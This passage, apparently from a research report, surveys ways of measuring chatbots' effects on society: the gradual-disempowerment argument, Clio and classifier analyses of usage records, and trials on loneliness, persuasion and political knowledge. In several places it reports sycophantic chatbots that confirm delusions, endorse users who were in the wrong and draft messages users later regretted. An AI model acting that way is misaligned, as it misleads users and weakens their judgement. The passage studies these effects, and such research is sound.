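The wider claim, that these problems together separate what a society wants from what its institutions do, is more speculative. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still lack population-level studies of how AI use changes group reasoning and collective belief. They also consider the view that societies will adapt, as they did to the printing press and the internet, but reply that AI is developing so fast that institutions may have years, not decades, to adjust. That is a reason for concern, but agencies can sometimes change their procedures quickly when a flood of comments forces them to.

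### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the more ambitious argument that people could slowly lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. They think all three serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because all three need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could do most of this work, institutions would have less reason to look after people.

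The argument combines facts about the present with predictions about the future.

| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| Economies depend on people's work and spending | Data: labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending is about 70% |
| States that need their citizens less become less responsive to them | Analogy with states that live on oil revenue |
| Power in one system can corrupt another | Historical cases, such as the tobacco industry's influence on policy and culture |
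| AI replaces human labour and judgement in almost every role | Forecast |
| People permanently lose the ability to correct course | Conjecture |

The labour figure supports Kulveit and colleagues' description of today's economy, but labour's share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century despite repeated waves of automation, which makes their forecast harder to defend. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to others, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work. This difference is plausible, but the historical figures cannot confirm it.

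*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the economic part as a chain of events in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Setting out the chain helps identify where governments could intervene, for instance by supporting people's incomes, but it does not make the steps more likely.

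Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose jobs or influence may organise, strike, vote for new laws or refuse to use the technology, and any of these could slow or reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and resist, and they answer that companies profiting from AI could use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make resistance harder. It might, but they do not show that resistance would fail.

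The slanted answer on nuclear power is only loosely connected to this argument, because it might shift a national decision while people kept their jobs, votes and ability to change their minds. The closest link is an idea that Kulveit and colleagues share with Zwetsloot and Dafoe, that society can be harmed even when every AI system works as intended.

### Why simple totals can mislead

Most of these calculations assume that effects last. In the persuasion experiments, about 40 per cent of a conversation's effect remained after a month. Suppose someone has one such conversation every month for a year, each with the same immediate effect. If the effects lasted in full, the total after the twelfth conversation would be 12 times the effect of one. If each effect falls to 40 per cent of its previous size every month, the total is only about 1.7 times (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² and so on). If the 40 per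 cent that survives the first month then lasts, the total is 5.4 times. It is impossible to tell from a single follow-up after one month which of the last two totals is closer to the truth.

Effects can also cancel out. Li and colleagues note that a later answer may correct an earlier one, and two popular assistants might lean in opposite directions. If half the population moved 0.1 standard deviations towards nuclear power and half moved the same distance away, the average would not change, and the share more than two standard deviations above it would rise only from 2.28 to 2.33 per cent. Larger opposing shifts would be more worrying, because they could divide the public without changing the average.

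People in experiments are probably more attentive than people at home, since researchers pay them to take part and often keep them on one subject for several minutes. A rough correction is to multiply the effect in the experiment by the share of the population that asks the question, and then by how attentive those people are compared with the participants. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a slanted answer moves participants by one point on a 100-point scale, a fifth of adults ask about nuclear power, and they are half as attentive. The average opinion then moves by 0.1 points. With a standard deviation of 25 points, an evenly split referendum would shift by about 0.16 percentage points, instead of the four points in the earlier example.

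Experiments may also understate the effect on some users. Someone who asks a chatbot a question because he has to make a decision may take the answer more seriously than a participant discussing a topic the researcher chose. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) compares short experiments to studying diet by measuring one meal in a laboratory. The meal can show how the body processes food, but not what years of eating that way would do.

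Another difficulty is estimating what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone who asked a chatbot about nuclear power might otherwise have read a newspaper, searched the web or asked a friend, and those sources have slants too. The chatbot's effect is the difference between its influence and theirs. If it replaced a newspaper with the same slant, its effect on that reader would be zero, however persuasive the answer was. If it replaced several sources that disagreed with each other, the effect could be larger.

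Counting only users can also underestimate the total effect. Parikh and colleagues point out that people who never use AI are still exposed to it through institutions and other people. For example, a user who becomes more sceptical of nuclear power may persuade her family. Effects on people who did not use the product are called spillover. Spillover also makes comparisons between users and non-users misleading, because the non-users may have changed as well.

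Benefits multiply in the same way as harms. If a product causes harm in 100,000 of a billion conversations but prevents an equally serious harm in one of every 1,000, it prevents a million harms, ten times as many as it causes. Parikh and colleagues mention patients who use AI to understand medical terms and prepare questions for their doctors, and Li and colleagues cite research in which AI companions temporarily reduced loneliness. Rose developed his argument to improve public health. He calculated that lowering the whole population's blood pressure by 10 millimetres of mercury would reduce the deaths attributable to blood pressure by about 30 per cent.

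A company that publishes only the harms or only the benefits of its chatbot gives a distorted picture. But some harms are hard to offset. For example, better medical advice for millions of people would not make it acceptable for the same chatbot to sway a referendum.

### Elections

Some researchers think fears about AI and elections were overstated. One argument is that voters already had access to more misleading material than they could read, so producing more of it cheaply makes little difference unless it gains their attention. Many voters have settled loyalties, and opposing campaigns can use the same tools. The New Hampshire calls are at least consistent with this view. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report how many people the calls reached and that the calls led to an investigation in several states, but not how many voters stayed home because of them.

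Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reply that fake content can do damage without persuading anyone, because it is easy to produce and slow to check. In March 2022, a crude fake video appeared to show President Zelenskyy calling on Ukrainians to surrender. People quickly recognised it as false, but the Ukrainian government still had to spend time refuting it in the first weeks of the invasion. This did harm, though much less than a changed election result would.

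The sceptics' argument about attention is strong for mass-produced fakes, which compete with everything else a voter sees. It is weaker for an assistant's ordinary answers, because the user asked for them and is likely to read at least part of them. An election without an obvious AI scandal is also weak evidence about a slant in those answers, since a shift of a fraction of a point would be hard to distinguish from the effects of the candidates, the economy and the news. For the same reason, a surprising result would be weak evidence that an assistant had changed it.

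## Measuring effects from records of real use

Many calculations of aggregate effects rely on invented numbers, such as the share of adults who ask a chatbot about nuclear power. A developer could replace some of these with real numbers, because it has records of what people ask its chatbot and how the chatbot answers. But the conversations are private, and there are far too many for people to read. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of ChatGPT's consumer plans sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. Developers therefore have language models read the conversations and give staff only totals and general descriptions.

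### How Clio works

Anthropic analyzes records of real use with Clio, a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe in *Clio* (2024). The tool first extracts features from each conversation. Ordinary software can compute some, such as the number of turns, while a Claude model writes others, such as a short summary of what the user wanted.

Clio then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A standard algorithm sorts the embeddings into groups, and a model reads a sample of the summaries in each group and writes a title and description. Clio also arranges the groups into broader categories, so an analyst can start with a few dozen categories and work down to thousands of groups. For example, it put a request for a caption for a video about small businesses in a group about social media captions, within a larger category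 about digital marketing.

There are four privacy checks along the way:

1. The model that summarises a conversation has instructions to leave out private details.
2. Clio discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. The model that describes a group has the same instructions about private details.
4. Another model reads the finished descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

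Anthropic counts a detail as private even if it identifies only a small organisation or a village of 100 people. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final descriptions. But they could not offer a mathematical guarantee, because Clio produces free text and its privacy depends on models following their instructions. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines ways to extract private information from summaries like Clio's, and gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size.

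Clio's sorting seems accurate enough for describing common uses. It reproduced the known categories of 19,476 invented conversations with 94 per cent accuracy, and 84 per cent on a similar set about harmful subjects. Staff also read 200 real conversations and judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate. Most errors were in long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some of the subjects.

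Clio can reveal harms that no single conversation would. In one case it found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic banned them. Anthropic applies weaker privacy protections to investigations like this than to its research on general use. It leaves out the minimum group size and the final audit, and it can trace the results to individual accounts. A few authorised employees may then read the conversations.

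Clio could also help with the slanted answer on nuclear power, but only if an analyst looked for a slant. Grouping conversations by what users wanted would show how many people asked about nuclear power, but not how the chatbot answered them. The analyst would have to add another feature, such as which side the answer put first or how much space it gave each side. This would probably be affordable, since Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

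### OpenAI's classifiers

OpenAI's published studies start from a list of features to look for. They use classifiers, each of which is a language model prompted to check whether a message or conversation has a particular feature.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used 25 classifiers to study emotional use of the chatbot. Five checked for broad signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, dependence and problems with self-esteem. If one of these detected a sign, narrower classifiers checked for related details, such as whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name. This saved computing power, because most conversations have little emotional content. The researchers kept the classifiers' results but did not read or store the conversations for the study.

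A classifier produces a rate that researchers can compare between months or groups of users, but it detects only what its designers thought to look for. Clio is better at finding uses that nobody expected. OpenAI's researchers also linked their results to internal user identifiers, so they could see whether a person's conversations changed over time. This is particularly useful for studying harms that build up slowly, but it requires the company to keep more information about each person.

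### What people do with ChatGPT

Chatterji and colleagues used classifiers to study what people use ChatGPT for. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. Software removed personal details, and a model then classified each message using up to ten earlier messages as context. The sample excluded deleted conversations and users who said they were under 18, were not logged in, or had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages.

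Practical guidance, writing and requests for information made up about 77 per cent of use. By June 2025, 73 per cent of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. Only 1.9 per cent were about relationships and personal reflection. This conflicts with an earlier analysis of online posts and articles, which ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues suspect that the posts were unrepresentative. That seems likely, because people have more reason to post about an emotional conversation than about asking for a recipe.

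Even 1.9 per cent would have been about 50 million messages a day in June 2025. The study excluded users known to be under 18, and teenagers' messages might change the percentage.

The study is less informative about politics, because none of its 24 categories covers political questions. A question about nuclear power would probably be classed as a request for specific information, along with questions about film stars and train times.

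### Emotional use and signs of crisis

Phang and colleagues looked more closely at emotional use. They analysed over three million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. They focused on users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to the model aloud, and compared a random sample of them with the heaviest users.

Even among about 6,000 heavy users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. But the top tenth of users for each classifier triggered it regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations. This small group would not be visible in an average across all users. The pattern differs from the one Rose described, in which a slight change in everyone produces most of the harm.

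The researchers also followed heavy users over time. For most, emotional signs stayed level or became less common, but for a small number they became more common. The researchers could not tell from the records whether the chatbot or something else in those people's lives caused the increase, which is one reason they also ran a randomised trial.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave percentage estimates for all of ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted these into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users.

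| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

One person may appear in more than one row. The suicide figures use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

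The first two rows count ChatGPT users in distress, whether or not ChatGPT caused the distress. Any product with 800 million users will have many who are ill or suicidal. The figures are still useful because they show how many people could be affected if the chatbot responds badly.

OpenAI also used real conversations to check whether an update had improved ChatGPT's replies. It estimated that replies that fell short of its standards became about 65 per cent less common in conversations about severe mental illness and suicide, and about 80 per cent less common in conversations about emotional reliance. This is a better use of the records than counting distressed users, because OpenAI can control how its model replies. But clinicians who rated the same replies agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, and a better reply does not necessarily leave the user better off.

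### Why rare events are hard to count

OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its estimates considerably. An invented example shows why.

Suppose a company has a million conversations, and 1,000 of them (0.1 per cent) involve a real crisis. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, meaning it flags 90 per cent of the real cases, and a specificity of 99.5 per cent, meaning it correctly passes 99.5 per cent of the other conversations. It therefore flags 900 real cases, but it also flags 0.5 per cent of the 999,000 other conversations, which adds 4,995 false alarms. In total it flags 5,895 conversations, or about 0.59 per cent, and only about 15 per cent of those involve a real crisis.

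If the company reported the flagged rate as the crisis rate, it would overstate the problem almost sixfold. It can correct the figure if it knows how often the classifier makes mistakes. Let p be the true rate, f the flagged rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The flagged rate is made up of real cases and false alarms:

f = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives:

p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

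In the example, this is (0.005895 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.000895 / 0.895 = 0.1 per cent, the true rate.

The correction works only if the company knows the specificity very precisely. The table shows what happens if the real specificity is 99.5 per cent but the company uses a slightly different figure.

| Specificity the company assumes | Corrected crisis rate |
|---|---|
| 99.4% | −0.01%, which is impossible |
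| 99.5% | 0.10% |
| 99.6% | 0.21% |
| 99.9% | 0.54% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point either doubles the estimated rate of crises or reduces it to zero. Sensitivity matters much less. If the company assumed 80 per cent instead of 90, the corrected rate would be 0.11 per cent.

To measure the specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence, people would have to check how the classifier labelled about 19,000 conversations that involved no crisis. Even then, the corrected rate could be anywhere from about zero to 0.2 per cent. Checking that many conversations would also undermine the privacy that the classifiers are meant to protect.

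Changes over time are easier to measure, as long as the classifier's error rates stay the same. If the true rate of crises fell from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent, the flagged rate would fall from about 0.59 to 0.54 per cent. The number of false alarms would barely change, so the company could be fairly confident that crises had become less common. But the flagged rate would fall by only 8 per cent, even though the true rate had halved.

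A company can make a classifier stricter to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more real cases. OpenAI says it must accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of dangerous conversations. Its announcement does not include the sensitivity or specificity behind its percentages, so outsiders cannot tell how far off those figures might be. Classifiers used to block content also miss cases. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that some harmful content got through, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity.

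### Anthropic's study of users' judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that might weaken people's ability to think and act for themselves. They studied 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025.

The researchers looked for three problems. A chatbot might distort a user's beliefs about reality, for example by confirming a delusion. The user might also let it make moral judgements for him, such as whether his partner is a bad person, or make decisions that should depend on his own values, such as what to say when ending a relationship. Because a transcript rarely shows someone's real values, the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to cause these problems.

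A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each problem. The researchers also used Clio's method to group and describe the worrying conversations, to look for patterns they had not specified.

Severe potential for distorting beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two problems was rarer. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

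When the chatbot distorted beliefs, it more often agreed with something the user already believed than invented a falsehood. In some conversations, it treated ordinary events as proof that people were persecuting the user. In others, it wrote messages that the user sent to a romantic partner and later regretted.

The researchers found evidence that beliefs had actually become distorted in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and that people had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. They think the true rates are probably higher, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never return to say so. This is reasonable, but false alarms could make the estimates too high.

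If 0.076 per cent of conversations received a severe rating for distorted beliefs, false alarms cannot have exceeded that share. The method's specificity must therefore have been at least 99.92 per cent, much better than in the invented example. But even at 99.95 per cent, about two-thirds of the severe ratings would be wrong. Sharma and colleagues warn readers not to treat their rates as precise. They report that over 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this measure counts a severe rating as close to a moderate one, so it does not show how many severe ratings were wrong.

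They also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common, especially around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but the people giving ratings may also have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, users have less reason to complain about them, so personal conversations could make up a larger share of those rated.

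Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems. OpenAI had already learned from its sycophantic GPT-4o update that people can approve of replies that are bad for them. Anthropic's finding suggests that the problem is not limited to one release, and that developers should be careful about training models on such ratings.

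The slanted answer on nuclear power could count as a moderate distortion of beliefs, because that level includes biased information. But the rating model would have to detect the bias, and a tester had already read the answer and passed it.

### What happens outside the conversation

Even a perfect classifier can analyse only what is in the record. A transcript might show that someone asked about nuclear power and received a slanted answer, but not whether they read it to the end, believed it or voted differently. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, Clio cannot directly observe the full effects of AI on society. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether someone came back a week later and described what had happened.

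People who do not use a chatbot leave no record, so the company cannot see how other people's use affects them. The company also cannot see how a politician responds when voters become more sceptical.

The records also don't show what would have happened without the product (the counterfactual). Comparing heavy users with light users does not solve this problem. Phang and colleagues found more signs of emotional dependence among the heaviest users, but people who already feel lonely may use a chatbot more. Similarly, if people who often ask about nuclear power are more sceptical of it, they may have been sceptical before they asked.

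Records are still valuable for measuring exposure, since without them researchers would have to guess how many people had received the slanted answer.

### Company data and donated data

A company that analyses its own records decides which harms to count, how to define them and whether to publish the results. Tamkin and colleagues admit that competition gives developers a reason to keep usage data private. A company may also be reluctant to publish a figure that could be used against it in a lawsuit.

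Some of these studies include findings that are unflattering to the companies that published them. OpenAI estimated that more than a million of its users a week might be planning suicide or have suicidal intent, and Anthropic reported that people liked conversations that might harm them. Academics from MIT, Harvard, Duke and the University of Toronto worked on some of the studies. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published many of the prompts they used, so other researchers can apply the same definitions elsewhere. But outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on the original conversations without the company's permission, unless a law gives them access.

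Researchers can study public posts without the developer's permission. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) analysed 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. Difficulties with self-control were the most common theme. Such posts can help researchers decide what to look for, but they cannot show how common a problem is, because people join an addiction forum when they think they are addicted.

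Data donation, in which users give researchers copies of their own conversations to read, is more promising. The closest example among these studies is WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its creators offered free access to OpenAI's models through a separate website to users who agreed to share what they wrote. Chatterji and colleagues used WildChat to check their classifiers against human judgements without reading private ChatGPT messages.

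People who agree to publish their conversations are unlikely to be typical users. WildChat, for example, contains unusually many requests to write prompts for image generators. These people may also behave differently because they know that others will read what they write. A donated conversation may include private information about a friend or relative who never agreed to share it.

Donated conversations would be a poor way to count crises. If 0.15 per cent of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, 1,000 typical donors would include only one or two of them, and people in that situation may be less willing to donate. Donated conversations would be better for studying slanted answers, because so many people receive them. Researchers could ask volunteers for their conversations about nuclear power with several companies' chatbots, survey the volunteers' opinions before and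 after, and check whether the answers lean the same way.

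## Experiments that follow people over time or test whole groups

Researchers can run a randomised trial to find out what people would have thought or done without a chatbot, which usage records cannot show. Google did this for short conversations in its manipulation experiments, but a trial can also follow people for weeks.

Even a long study can't establish cause without random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers AI companions, but only 37 per cent of them answered a second survey about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. However, users chose how much time to spend with their companions, and those who were becoming unhappy for other reasons may have spent more.

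*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that random assignment identifies the effect of being assigned to a chatbot, not the effect of what the chatbot then says. A therapist and an internet troll assigned to the same rude chatbot may have very different conversations with it. This limit matters less to a developer deciding on a release, because the developer chooses the model and has to accept whatever conversations follow.

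### Trials lasting several weeks

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the first long trials of ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which each combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

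The differences between the groups were small. For the same amount of daily use, people with the neutral and expressive voices ended up less lonely than people who typed (coefficients of 0.04 and 0.03, on a scale from 1 to 4) and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who chose their own topics, but less dependent.

The version people received affected how long they used it. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. Because the comparison holds daily use constant, it leaves out any harm or benefit the voice caused by keeping people talking longer.

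Fang and colleagues also found that people who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. Daily use was not randomly assigned, so this finding, like those from usage records, cannot show that longer use caused these differences. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample, but there was no group without a chatbot for comparison, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could have caused the changes.

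In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute instead varied the chatbot's personality. They made five versions of an open model by adjusting its internal calculations. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in getting to know the user. The coldest was formal and distant. The researchers assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for short conversations every weekday for four weeks, and 89 per cent finished.

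In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points. But over the month, the relationship-seeking versions made people about six points sadder when conversations ended and raised their interest in future AI companionship by a similar amount. A company that compared the versions for a day or two would see only the higher early ratings. OpenAI made a similar mistake with its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

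Kirk and colleagues classed 23 per cent of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that giving 23 people a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one would add one person to this group, or about 43,000 people per million users. The evidence for this ratio is fairly weak, and the two versions probably differ more than most commercial products do from each other.

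The month of conversations had no detectable effect on health, however. The difference in emotional health between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. Social health did not differ significantly either. An effect within that range would hardly matter to any one person. But if a whole population moved by 0.05 standard deviations, about 20,000 people in every million would cross the midpoint, so a null result in a trial does not rule out a sizeable aggregate effect.

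People assigned to discuss their feelings and personal lives had slightly worse emotional health at the end than people assigned to discuss British policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with 1,506 people in a separate study who had only one conversation, the policy group had improved and the personal group had stayed the same. This suggests that the personal group missed a benefit rather than suffered direct harm, although people were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

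### The trials of 2026

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 American participants for three weeks. Some discussed personal problems every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. Others had no chatbot, a comparison group that Fang and colleagues lacked.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used the neutral one, scoring 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale (0.20 standard deviations). They also became more inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot, relative to friends and family. But they spent no less time with other people and were no less intellectually humble. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbot styles, and 55 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic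 one.

A chatbot's memory of the user may matter less than the user's familiarity with the chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots used a survey about the participant, some remembered earlier sessions, and some did neither. How useful people found the chatbot and how close they felt to it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. However, everyone used a chatbot every day, so the trial randomised personalisation but not repeated use.

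One conversation can also influence what people do weeks later. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,302 British adults to a 20-minute chat with GPT-4o about either a personal problem or their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed its advice, as did 60 per cent of the hobby group. The hobby group's figure suggests that people readily report following advice. The groups did not differ in lasting well-being.

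Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the newest trial in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They recruited 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. They paid one group to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other for one day, and blocked access through a browser extension. Taking chatbots away can measure the effect on established users, whereas giving people a chatbot works best with people who don't yet have one.

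Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16. The 14-day group also saw 0.18 standard deviations more people in person and felt better supported. Their mood, broader well-being and working hours did not change detectably. When Zhao and colleagues asked participants how their social lives had changed, 42 per cent of the responses described little or no change, and about 8 per cent mentioned asking people for things they would otherwise have asked an AI for, such as recipes from relatives.

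This is the best evidence so far that an assistant can affect people's social lives even when they use it for practical tasks, but it is not strong. Zhao and colleagues designed their study to detect an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations, and their result for loneliness is compatible with anything from almost zero to nearly 0.2. Participants knew which group they were in. More of the one-day group dropped out (26 per cent, compared with 14 per cent), although the results were similar after correcting for this. All participants were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who depend on it most may not have taken part.

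Trials of products designed to help people have had better results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) followed students at several universities for six weeks and found that a well-being app improved their sense of belonging compared with a control group. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot designed to change how people think about a breakup. A month later, distress had fallen by 9.8 points among those who used it and 7.3 points among those who did not. These results are weak evidence about general assistants, but they are a reason not to assume that talking more to a chatbot is harmful.

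### Judgement and political knowledge

An assistant can also affect how people treat each other. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed their behaviour in 51 per cent of cases.

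They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Afterwards, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot were about 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments where people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict. Telling participants that the reply came from a person rather than an AI made no significant difference.

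One possible explanation, from the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often. Each experiment lasted one session and measured what people intended to do, so it is unclear how many friendships would suffer. Still, a grader reading one of these replies might see only a sympathetic answer to an upset person.

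Trials on political knowledge are more reassuring. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 13 per cent of eligible British voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 election. In a trial, 1,147 people researched two political topics using either a chatbot or an internet search. Both groups became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, by nearly the same amount. The chatbot users also finished 6 to 10 per cent faster.

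The researchers had decided in advance how small a difference they would treat as negligible, and the whole range of uncertainty fell within that limit. In a further trial with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic made no detectable difference. These results are hard to reconcile with the single-conversation experiments in which chatbots changed opinions by ten points or more. People looking up facts may be harder to sway than people discussing one issue, but the trials do not test this.

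Taylor and Richey report a similar result in *AI chatbots and political learning*. In two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety, people who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no outside help, and about as much as people who used Google.

Internet search is a sensible comparison because it is what many people would otherwise use. In the British trial, researching a topic also moved people towards progressive views, by about the same amount with a chatbot as with a search engine. If the trial had only compared chatbot users before and after, the whole shift would have looked like an effect of the chatbot. The models in that trial are now old, though, and Luettgau and colleagues note that search engines now include AI summaries, which makes it harder to find a comparison without AI.

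### Measuring variety

All these trials compare averages, which can hide a change in how much people differ. Suppose people's views on nuclear power average 50 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 25. An assistant always gives the same moderate answer, and each user moves halfway towards 50. Someone at 90 moves to 70, and someone at 10 to 30. The average is still 50, so a trial would find no effect. But the standard deviation has halved, and if views follow a normal distribution, the share of people above 75 has fallen from 16 per cent to 2 per cent.

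This is an example of homogenisation, a loss of variety in what people write or think when many use the same few models. It may be harmless or even welcome if the extreme views were mistaken, but it is more worrying if a country needs people who will argue for unpopular ideas.

Writing raises the same difficulty. If 100 people wrote a short story with an assistant and 100 wrote one without, judges who read the stories separately might prefer the assisted ones, even if most of those had the same plot. Each writer would have a good reason to use the assistant, but readers would have less variety to choose from. Scoring each story on its own could not reveal this, because similarity shows only when stories are compared.

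Researchers therefore have to measure variety across the group. They could compare every story with every other story written under the same conditions, which for 100 stories means 4,950 pairs, and calculate the average similarity. They should not treat the pairs as independent evidence, because one eccentric writer's story would appear in 99 of them. Variety in opinions is easier to measure because many trials already record each participant's views before and after. Researchers could report the change in the spread of those views alongside the change in the average.

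### When one person's use affects another

The deactivation trial did not study the relatives who supplied recipes, and Cheng and colleagues' research did not study the people its participants described having conflicts with. According to Help Net Security, partners, friends and family can be harmed by a sycophantic chatbot without being able to tell that it played a part.

Such spillovers can make a trial's estimate of the total effect wrong. Suppose opposition to nuclear power in a town starts at 50 points. A slanted assistant raises each user's opposition by one point. Users also talk to their neighbours, which raises everyone's opposition by up to two more points, in proportion to the share of the town that uses the assistant.

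| Share of the town using the assistant | Average among users | Average among non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 50 |
| Half | 52 | 51 |
| Everybody | 53 | – |

If researchers randomly give the assistant to half the town, they find a difference of one point between users and non-users. The true effect of everyone using it is three points, but the trial misses two-thirds of that because the non-users have changed too.

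Spillovers can also make an effect look too large. Suppose 100 people apply for 50 jobs, and a chatbot helps half of them write better applications. If 35 of the users and 15 of the others get jobs, the chatbot seems to raise a person's chance of a job from 30 to 70 per cent. But if everyone used it, there would still be only 50 jobs, so the average chance would stay at 50 per cent.

The main precedent for the deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues, and the model for its design, was a study by Hunt Allcott and colleagues, who asked people to give up Facebook or Instagram around the 2020 American election and measured their emotional state. That study showed that researchers could run such a trial on established users of a very large platform during an important political event. Like other trials of this kind, both measure what happens when one person stops using a product, which may differ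 from what would happen if a society had never had it. For example, a person who leaves Facebook alone may miss invitations that his friends still post there, but if everyone left, his friends would have to invite people some other way.

### Randomising whole groups

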